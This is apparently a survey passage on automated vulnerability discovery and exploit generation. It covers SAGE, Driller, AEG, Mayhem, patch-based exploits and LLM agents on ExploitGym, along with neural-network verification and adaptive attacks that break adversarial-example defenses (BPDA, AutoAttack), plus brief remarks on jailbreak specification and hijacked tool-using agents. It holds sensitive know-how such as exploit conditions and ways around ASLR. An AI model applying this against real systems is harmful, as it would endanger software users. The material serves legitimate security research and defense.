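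Microsoft used concolic execution on a large scale in its SAGE tool. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008) tested SAGE on a serious flaw in the Windows code for animated cursors, which extensive random fuzzing and static analysis (examining code without running it) had missed. Starting from a valid cursor file, and with no information about the file format, SAGE produced a crashing file after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests. Microsoft had already fixed this flaw, so the researchers knew it existed. But SAGE also found more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows applications.

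Microsoft then ran SAGE on hundreds of applications between 2007 and 2012, using over 400 machine-years of computing. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, credit this kind of testing with one-third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. That share is large given that Microsoft typically ran SAGE last, after methods that needed less computing had found the easy bugs.

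### Calling the solver only when fuzzing stalls

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) combines a fuzzer, which is fast but can't guess exact values, with a solver, which finds those values but can't handle the large number of paths through a program.

1. AFL fuzzes the program, guided by coverage as usual.
2. When AFL stops finding anything new, Driller traces the inputs that AFL has saved and looks for branches that none of them took.
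3. The solver calculates inputs that take those branches.
4. AFL continues from the new inputs.

One of the test programs checks electrical designs and first requires one of two exact 32-bit numbers as input. A random guess is right about once in 2.1 billion tries. AFL got stuck after reaching 58 blocks of code. The solver supplied the numbers, and after two more rounds of help from the solver, AFL found a crash about 2¼ hours into the run.

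Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, for up to 24 hours each. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, as many as the top team in the qualifying round. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver found new inputs for 13 of them. In those 13, the solver's inputs accounted for only 15% of the jumps between blocks that Driller discovered, and fuzzing from those inputs accounted for another 57%.

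The comparison is slightly uneven because Driller had 64 extra processor cores to share among the programs, but more cores would hardly have helped AFL guess a 32-bit number. More importantly, fuzzing alone found 68 of the 77 crashes, so although solvable structure improved automation, most of the crashes could be found without it.

Two of the contest's leading systems, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, also used concolic execution. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers it among their techniques, under the name dynamic symbolic execution.

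### On-off patterns in a neural network

KLEE could not treat floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation to fractions, as unknowns, and a neural network calculates with little else. The useful branches are also not in the network's code but inside the neurons. The common neurons with two modes, zero and not zero, are called *ReLUs* (rectified linear units):

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the inputs that produce the pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These inequalities correspond to a path condition. Finding the smallest value of a linear formula under linear inequalities is called *linear programming*, and computers do it efficiently even with many variables. The difficulty is again the number of patterns, which can be as high as 2ⁿ for n units.

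A network with two units is small enough to solve by hand. It takes one number x and chooses between classes A and B. The lead of A over B, called the *margin*, is

m = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1)

The class changes from A to B when the margin m falls below 0. At the original input, x = 0, the margin is 1. The attacker may change x by at most ε in either direction.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Margin |
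|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x up to 0 | 1 |
| On | Off | x from 0 to 0.5 | 1 + x |
| On | On | x above 0.5 | 3 − 3x |
| Off | On | None | – |

With ε = 0.9, the smallest margin is 3 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.3, at x = 0.9. Because this margin is positive, no permitted input changes the class, and the network is provably safe within this bound. With ε = 1.2, the input x = 1.2 gives a margin of −0.6, so the attack succeeds.

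Gradient descent from zero could miss that attack. The margin rises just to the right of zero and is flat to the left, so small steps in either direction don't reduce it. The attacker would have to restart from a point above 0.5. The exact method doesn't depend on the starting point, because it accounts for every pattern.

A tool can avoid examining the patterns one at a time by bounding the margin over many of them together. With ε = 0.9, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.9, and the second's between 0 and 0.8. Combining the worst cases gives a margin of at least 1 + 0 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. This bound is too loose to prove safety, because no single input produces both worst cases. The tool therefore splits the problem on the second unit. If that unit is off, the margin is at least 1. If it is on, x is above 0.5, so the first unit must be on too, and the margin is at least 0.3. The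 margin is positive in both cases, which proves safety. This method is called *branch and bound*, and in a large network one good bound can eliminate an enormous number of patterns.

### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. In principle, 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

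Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts their values, and it splits a unit into on and off cases only after several corrections have failed. Often it had to split only about 10% of the units.

Reluplex was still slow. It took a total of about 110 hours to prove, for 41 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and it ran out of time on the other four. For another property, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which the network gave different advice from the lookup table it was meant to replace.

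By 2026 these networks had become an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, included the same 45 networks with 186 questions, and three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied a lot with the type of network:

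| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The last row overstates the pace of progress. Some VGG-16 questions let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units fixed, while others let the attacker change all 150,528 values in the image. The percentages for the other image classifiers are, if anything, too low, because the organizers of those tests removed the images that were easiest to verify.

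The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is much harder to verify. It multiplies calculated values together and uses exponentials, so fixing an on-off pattern doesn't make it linear. The competition's transformers were tiny, and the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result needs some caution because the test's designers had excluded nearly all images with known attacks, so wrong "safe" answers could easily have gone unnoticed.

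Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, one of the stronger tools, and one from α,β-CROWN. False proofs are much harder to catch than false counterexamples, which are easy to expose by running the network on them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so different software may assign different labels to an input very close to the border between two classes. To handle this, the 2026 competition ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. It did not count violations that appeared only within a tolerance of 0.0001 as disproof of another tool's "safe" answer.

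Writing a verifier has also become easier to automate. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that uses a language model to write software. Vibecheck came second overall and settled 3,108 questions.

### Attacks and proofs

Neural network verification helps defenders more than attackers. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, then made one simple attempt at a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but it proved only 544 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, both tools found 33 counterexamples, so an attacker with a working gradient would gain little there from using α,β-CROWN.

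The gap was much larger on a test whose designers had hidden counterexamples from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, and α,β-CROWN found 45. Results on defenses that make gradients useless might be closer to these, if the defenses are small enough to verify.

Defenders can use proofs to build a *certified defense*, a model with a guarantee for particular inputs. Its *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no attack within the bound succeeds. Accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound because the verifier may have run out of time on some safe images.

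Together, the proofs and the timeouts can place the true robust accuracy within a narrow range. Ladner and colleagues report that a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5% with a bound of 8/255. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 1.3% of images, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. No future attack within this bound can reduce accuracy below 35.5%.

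Accuracy is lower as a result. With the smaller bound of 2/255, a classifier of the same design labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.0% were certified. These networks also underwent *certified training*, which includes a verifier's worst-case bounds in the loss, so the weights adjust to keep the bounds tight as well as the answers correct. Even so, the verifier timed out on about 5% of the 60,000 questions about six such networks.

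Another approach takes less computation but gives only statistical guarantees. *Randomized smoothing*, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label wins by enough, it will very probably stay the winner for every image within a certain distance. This works for much larger networks because it doesn't need a solver, but each answer requires running the network many times.

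### A proof covers only what it states

The two-unit network is provably safe for ε = 0.9 but can fail for ε = 1.2, so whether it looks secure depends on the choice of ε. Certificates for photographs are limited in the same way. A certificate for ε = 8/255 doesn't cover shifting the image sideways by one pixel, and the bound is only a proxy for the changes people care about. Most of these certificates also apply to one image at a time, so certified accuracy on a test set can only estimate how the network will do on new images.

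The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what engineers want, because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance, direction and speed. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proof covers every combination of input values in that set, including those that no simulation tested.

Even there, the specification could be wrong. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the engineers later decided that the behavior was acceptable. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, which the property hadn't allowed for.

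### Why harmful text has no such specification

A verifier needs exact descriptions of the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs, and neither exists for jailbreaks. A developer could forbid one exact sentence, but the model could express the same content in many other ways.

A judge model could stand in for the missing formula. The question would then be whether any prompt of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces an answer that the judge flags. This question is precise, but the solver might return a prompt that merely exploits a mistake by the judge, and a "safe" result would not rule out harmful answers that the judge fails to recognize. The calculation is also infeasible at present. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Large language models have billions of parameters, and α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 questions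 about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

In the 2026 competition, the benchmark closest to a text specification is safeNLP. One of its two tasks is to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. Its designers took a sentence and generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an *embedding*. The designers then drew the smallest box around these points in 30-dimensional space. Verification tools must determine whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

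These answers are exact for the box but only loosely connected to language. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be impossible to type. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The verified classifier also has only about 4,000 parameters, and the much larger model that produces the embeddings remains unverified.

For agents that act through software tools, a tester can define the forbidden outcome exactly. But the language model is too large, and the text it may read too varied, to solve for an input that causes that outcome, so the tester still has to search for a working attack.

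## Generating a working exploit from a flaw

A fuzzer or solver that crashes a program has found a flaw, but most attackers want more than a crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *proof of concept*, an input showing that a flaw exists and an attacker can reach it, from a working exploit, which lets the attacker do something new, such as run their own code.

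Some flaws cannot be turned into a working exploit. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. The source code is plainly wrong, but a modern compiler would probably reserve 16 bytes for the buffer, so the extra two would do no harm. Telling whether a flaw is exploitable therefore requires examining the compiled program and its memory as well as the source code. According to *AEG*, the state of the art in 2011 was for a person "to think very hard" about whether a flaw was exploitable.

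### The exploit formula

*Automatic exploit generation* turns this into a question for a constraint solver. A path condition already describes the inputs that reach the flaw. The tool adds a second condition, which describes what the attacker wants to happen next:

Π_bug(x) ∧ Π_exploit(x) = true

Here x is the input and ∧ means "and". The first condition holds if x causes a memory error in the program. The second holds if that error lets the attacker control what runs next. A processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register called the *instruction pointer*, so the second condition requires that this register receive an address the attacker chose and that the attacker's code be intact at that address. Any x that satisfies both conditions is an exploit.

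Suppose a program accepts messages that begin with "G" and copies them into an 8-byte buffer without checking their length. The return address occupies bytes 13 to 16, counting from the start of the buffer, and T is the address where the attacker wants the program to continue. The conditions are

- *Bug:* the first byte is "G", and the message is longer than 8 bytes.
- *Exploit:* the message has at least 16 bytes, and bytes 13 to 16 equal T.

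A fuzzer would soon find long messages that crash this program. But a random message of the right length has T in the right place only once in 2³² tries, and coverage gives almost no guidance because nearly every wrong address causes a crash. A solver can get the required bytes directly from the formula. If the program rejected messages containing a zero byte, and T contained one, the solver would find no solution for this T and the tool could try another.

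Only the second condition depends on the attacker's goal, so the goal is easy to change. An attacker who just wants a crash, for example, can use any invalid address.

### AEG and Mayhem

AEG, the system that Avgerinos and colleagues built, carries out the whole process in five steps.

1. It explores the source code symbolically until it finds a path that leads to a memory error. This path supplies the bug condition.
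2. It solves that condition alone, runs the compiled program on the resulting input, and records where the buffer and the return address are in memory.
3. It uses these positions to write the exploit condition.
4. It asks the solver for an input that satisfies both conditions. If there is none, it tries another version of the attacker's code or looks for another flaw.
5. It runs the program on the solver's answer and checks whether a command shell opens.

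AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for previously unknown flaws. It took just under two minutes on average and about 21 minutes at most. These figures don't give a success rate, because Avgerinos and colleagues chose the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities and tabulated only the successes.

Much of the difficulty was in reaching the flaws. AEG builds on KLEE, which found only one of the exploited bugs when it ran alone. KLEE considers inputs of every length up to a maximum. AEG can estimate from the source code how long an input must be to overflow a buffer and skip shorter ones, which almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs it found within the time limit. For six of the 16 exploits, the user still had to supply part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address.

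AEG also needed the source code, and it handled only stack buffer overflows and *format string* flaws. In a format string flaw, a program treats an attacker's text as instructions for formatting its output.

*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) introduced Mayhem, a system that, unlike AEG, doesn't need source code. It works on compiled programs, which no longer contain named variables or buffers. Mayhem follows many paths at once until memory runs short, then saves some to disk and returns to them later. On programs that both systems could handle, it was on average 3.4 times slower than AEG. A later version of Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge.

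Mayhem built exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, and again two of the flaws were new. The fastest took two seconds and the slowest 3 hours 41 minutes. For ten of the programs, including six of the seven on Windows, the researchers supplied an input that already caused a crash, so Mayhem was mainly turning a known crash into an exploit. In an experiment on six such programs, Mayhem often missed the flaw within the time limit when the researchers removed a single character from the supplied input.

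### Starting from a security update

An attacker can also learn what triggers a bug from the patch that fixes it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared the old and patched versions of programs to find newly added checks. They then used a solver to look for an input that would fail the new check, and ran the old program on it.

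In their simplified example, a program takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The sum has 32 bits, so it starts again from zero at 2³². For the three largest inputs, the program therefore reserves at most two bytes when it needs about four billion. The update adds a check that the sum is larger than the input. Only those three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail the check, and a solver can find one immediately.

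The method worked on all five Microsoft programs tested. With the fastest technique for each program, it took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the two versions. In the slowest case, the comparison took all but about six seconds. But the method only works if the update adds a check that an exploit would fail, so it doesn't work when developers fix an overflow by enlarging the buffer instead.

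Brumley and colleagues also defined "exploit" more broadly than in the AEG work, counting any input that violated a stated safety policy. Three of their exploits at first only crashed the program, one froze the whole computer, and one exposed protected files. They had to confirm the last two by hand, because they had no automatic test for an endless loop or a leak of information.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits and that the paper automated only one of many steps. The objection is fair for the crashes as first generated, but Brumley and colleagues also report taking control in the three memory cases by choosing what to overwrite and repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to match.

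Even a partly automatic method is useful to attackers when computers receive updates at different times. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the computers it served, so someone who received an update early had plenty of time to attack computers that were still waiting for it. Brumley and colleagues suggested distributing encrypted updates, then releasing the short decryption key to everyone at once.

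*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a language model with downloadable weights, used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How protections changed the problem

AEG and Mayhem made no general attempt to defeat address randomization or non-executable memory, two protections that were already common. Both protections make the exploit condition much harder to write.

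*Address space layout randomization* (ASLR) puts parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts, so the attacker no longer knows T. If 20 bits of the address are random, a fixed guess is correct about once in a million launches, and most wrong guesses crash the program. Repeated guessing works only if the program restarts each time and nobody intervenes. Otherwise the attacker usually has to make the program reveal an address first, perhaps through a second flaw, and calculate the rest of the attack from that output, which a formula for one fixed input doesn't describe.

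*Non-executable memory* stops the processor from running bytes that the program stored as data. An attacker can still place code in a message and direct the instruction pointer to it, but the code won't run. Attackers usually get around this by reusing fragments of code that the program already contains. Instead of just one address, the tool then has to find a sequence of fragments that does something useful, which is in effect a program for Dullien's weird machine.

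Neither protection stopped automation completely. Cha and colleagues cite their group's earlier tool, Q, which could, with high probability, convert an exploit that these protections had broken into one that bypassed both.

Flaws in the *heap*, the region from which a program requests blocks of memory as it runs, are harder to exploit because what sits next to a buffer depends on which blocks the program has requested and released so far. On the stack, the compiler fixes the distance between a buffer and the return address. If a program requests heap blocks A, B and C and then releases B, the next request of that size may fill the gap between A and C, or it may go somewhere else. The attacker needs a series of inputs that puts something worth overwriting next to the buffer before the overflow, and each extra step multiplies the paths that a symbolic tool has to consider.

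Avgerinos and colleagues expected the extension to heap overflows to be straightforward, but later work suggests they were too optimistic. In *PhD Thesis*, Heelan recalls using much the same combination of formulas in 2009, starting from inputs that caused crashes. It worked where protections were limited, as on some internet-connected devices, but Heelan no longer considers it a reasonable way to generate exploits automatically for real-world software. The thesis covers only heap overflows in language interpreters, which are programs that run scripts. This restriction makes the problem easier because an attacker who supplies the script has considerable control over which memory blocks the interpreter requests.

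Other researchers narrowed the problem in similar ways. Chen and colleagues list separate tools for heap overflows, for operating system kernels, for particular protections, and for adapting an existing exploit to a new target.

### Exploit generation in 2026

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could do this work without such narrow assumptions. The benchmark has 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an exploit.

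To show success, the agent must submit a flag, a secret value it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A judge model then decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. This role is much smaller than the one judge models have in jailbreak research, because the flag already shows that an attack worked.

The main runs had the standard protections turned off. The researchers then turned them on and repeated only the tasks each agent had solved.

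| Model | Flags obtained | Intended flaw exploited | Still exploited with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 13.4%. These shares probably understate the agents' ability, since some flaws may be impossible to exploit and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. On the other hand, only one judge scored Mythos Preview's runs. In a check of 58 attacks, that judge made two mistakes, both times wrongly crediting the agent with using the intended flaw.

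The first two columns of results differ because some attacks used a flaw other than the one given. Usually, the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. Less often, it abandoned the given flaw as unusable and searched for another, in a few cases by fuzzing the program. An agent can thus alternate between finding and exploiting flaws, while AEG follows a fixed order.

The protections prevented most of the exploits, but some agents got past address randomization by overwriting only part of an address, which left fewer random bits to guess.

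Later models have scored higher, though the scores are hard to compare. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, nearly twice the figure from Wang and colleagues, so OpenAI probably ran the test differently. The same article gives 39.5% for the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for that general-purpose model, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives 48.5% for the specialized GPT-6 Cyber in November.

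A second benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far an attempt got even if it failed. It divides the work on 41 V8 flaws into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code, and ordinary programs check each one. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws with V8's main protection turned on. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on the benchmark, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Published accounts of the older flaws may have helped it on the original.

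Companies have also begun to use such agents at scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes a system with separate stages for finding flaws, validating them, assessing whether they can be exploited and writing fixes. In one run, it validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user gain extra privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

### Why an adversarial example needs no second step

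All programs on a given type of processor use the same instruction pointer, so researchers can write the condition for a takeover once and reuse it. Mayhem needed only two basic tests for its 29 programs, one for an instruction pointer the attacker could influence and one for format strings. The addresses varied between programs, but the tool could fill them in itself.

With an image classifier, finding a flaw and exploiting it are the same step, because a misclassified image within the perturbation bound is already a complete attack. By contrast, most of the bugs Mayhem found in Debian did not lead to working exploits.

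An attacker who needs one particular wrong label is a partial exception, because causing an arbitrary wrong label is then a weaker result, somewhat like a crash. The attacker can still use the same procedure after changing the loss to one that falls as the chosen label becomes more likely. This is usually harder within the same bound, but it doesn't require a new kind of tool. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are more clearly separate steps for agents that use software tools, because a hijacked agent may try to carry out the attacker's task and fail.

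Attackers of image classifiers mainly struggle to get the defense into a form they can search. Automatic exploit generation helps with a later step, which mostly isn't a problem for them. A detector adds a condition that resembles the second half of the exploit formula, but each defense has a different rule for acceptance.

Tools that generate exploits for programs need this kind of preparation too. Mayhem's designers had to write models of about 30 Linux system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. They could reuse those models across programs because all Linux programs use the same set of calls. Similarly, standard machine learning software automatically calculates gradients for all the common operations in a network. But a new defense often adds an operation whose gradient is missing or useless, such as rounding pixel values, and the attacker then has to work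 out how to search for an attack without that gradient.

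## Why attacks on learned defenses are redesigned for each defense

AFL can fuzz a compression tool and a font library using the same search method. Projected gradient descent, by contrast, works on a new defense only if the gradient still indicates how to change the input and the loss still tracks how close the attack is to succeeding. Many defenses remove one or the other.

### Obfuscated gradients

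Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that their design left attackers without a useful gradient. Adversarial examples still existed, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Gradients failed in three ways:

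- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, for example because the defense includes a step such as rounding.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defense processes the image in many rounds. The slopes of all the rounds multiply together, and the product shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

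The defense that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth has shattered gradients. Take a toy classifier with a single pixel x, which the defense rounds to r. Suppose the correct label's lead over the alternative is 2.5 − 10r. The original pixel is 0.24, which rounds to 0.2, so the lead is 0.5 and the label is right. The slope an attacker needs is the product of two others:

(slope of the lead in r) × (slope of r in x) = −10 × 0 = 0

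The second slope is zero at every pixel value except those exactly halfway between neighboring tenths. But raising the pixel to 0.26, which the usual bound permits, would give a lead of −0.5 and the wrong label.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Software computes a gradient by running the network forward, then going backward through the same steps and multiplying their slopes. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes a value only a little, so the function "output equals input", whose slope is 1, is a reasonable substitute. The product becomes −10 × 1 = −10, so the attacker can see that a brighter pixel reduces the lead. Two steps of 0.01 bring the pixel to 0.26, which fools the defense with its rounding still in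 place.

The substitute slope in BPDA is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps, but it can still be very effective. One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The classifier kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, and BPDA reduced this to zero. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

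Against a randomized defense, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. One defense resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had called an attack covering many more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Both repairs are reusable, but the attacker still has to find the blocked step and choose a substitute for it. Yao and colleagues compared several substitutes and found that the best one depended on the defense. Against thermometer encoding, treating the step's output as equal to its input left 18.5% accuracy, while a small network trained to imitate the encoding left 3.7%. Against JPEG compression, treating the output as equal to the input worked best. Tramèr and colleagues write that BPDA works only on steps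 that are already "almost differentiable".

A few checks can reveal that an attack is failing, though not how to fix it. If the attacker may change every pixel to any value, accuracy should drop to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one standard attack still left a ballot classifier with 16% accuracy under those conditions. Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does better than one using gradients. The evaluation of a purifier called CLIPure omitted that comparison. *CLIPure* (2025) later acknowledged that the software had failed to carry gradients through the purification steps, which hid the defense's weakness.

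### Thirteen defenses, studied one at a time

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020. For each one, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original tests might have been too weak, and built the simplest attack that would check the guess. Four of the cases show how much the problems differed. The last column gives accuracy under attack, except for the second defense.

| Defense | Why earlier attacks fell short | What worked | Claimed and actual result |
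|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Tiny changes to the image make the network's output jump, so each gradient is valid only very locally | Averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image | 50.0%, then 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | The attacks produced unusually confident mistakes, which the detector could recognize | Imitating the class scores of an ordinary image from another class | 71.4% of attacks detected, then none |
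| Error-correcting codes | Unneeded logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable | Removing those steps, changing the loss and restarting several times | 57%, then under 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | The loss rewarded progress that didn't help the attacker | Choosing one wrong label and fooling only that label's detector | 30%, then 11% |

The last defense had no obvious gradient problem, and its designers "seemed to have done everything right". A classifier chooses a label, and a separate detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as "dog", only the dog detector matters, but the designers' loss also rose when the truck detector became more confident. The attack could therefore use up the small change it was allowed to make to the image on a detector that the defense would never run. Fuzzers don't have this problem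 because a crash in any part of the program counts as a success.

Tramèr and colleagues group their methods into six themes, such as simplifying the loss or attacking only the most important component. No theme applied to more than seven of the thirteen defenses. But the attacks used only known techniques, and the hard part was working out which ones to use against each defense. These findings support studying each defense individually, but they also suggest that a program could try the known techniques in different combinations.

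There is an informal argument for doubting that any automated attack could be complete: for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. This is true, but it doesn't show that automated attacks are useless. A programmer can also stop a fuzzer with a hash check, yet fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs. How well an attack tool reused across defenses works depends on how often real defenses block it.

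### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from these four attacks:

- *APGD-CE* is projected gradient descent with the usual loss and an automatic step size.
- *APGD-DLR* uses the same search with a new loss, and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that produces a different label.
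- *Square Attack* makes random changes without using gradients, for up to 5,000 runs of the classifier.

AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%.

The search adjusts its step size automatically, whereas people used to choose it by hand. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation bound and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far.

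The new loss deals with a flaw in the usual one. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, it gives the same labels as before, but the correct label's probability can get so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

DLR = −(score of the correct label − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

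If a classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the first label is correct, the DLR loss is −3/4, and it stays −3/4 if the scores are 500, 200 and 100. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the APGD attack reduced accuracy to 79.67% with the usual loss and to 41.16% with DLR.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on 49 models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. After some adjustments, such as averaging gradients, it also found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomized defenses. No single attack would have been enough, since compared with the best of the four on the same model, APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59 and APGD-DLR by just under 12.

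AutoAttack fails mostly on defenses that don't behave like an ordinary classifier. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it only partly broke two of the four defenses that both groups tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely. It also can't be applied directly to many of the other defenses, including those that reject suspicious images. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that running existing attacks with default settings doesn't test a new defense sufficiently, because people had developed and tuned those attacks on earlier defenses.

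### Searching for an attack automatically

Yao and colleagues' tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), chooses the attack after examining the defense. It searches in five steps.

1. It tries BPDA at every suitable place in the network, with three possible substitutes, and then tries removing layers. It keeps the modified copy that is easiest to attack.
2. It tests 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. The eight basic attacks include all the methods in AutoAttack.
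3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and tests again, until one combination is left.
4. It looks for another attack that works on the images the first one failed to break, and then a third.
5. It uses the modified copy only to find candidate images, and counts a success only if the image also fools the original defense.

A3's search took between 40 minutes and about 26 hours per defense on one graphics card. On five adversarially trained models from the top of a public ranking, A3 lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack already worked well on these models because they are ordinary networks with unusual training. A3's large gains came on defenses with detectors, random steps or obfuscated gradients. On one detector, accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under A3 with three attacks, and 36.9% under the adaptive attack by the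 detector's designers. With eight attacks in sequence, A3 lowered accuracy to 26.87%.

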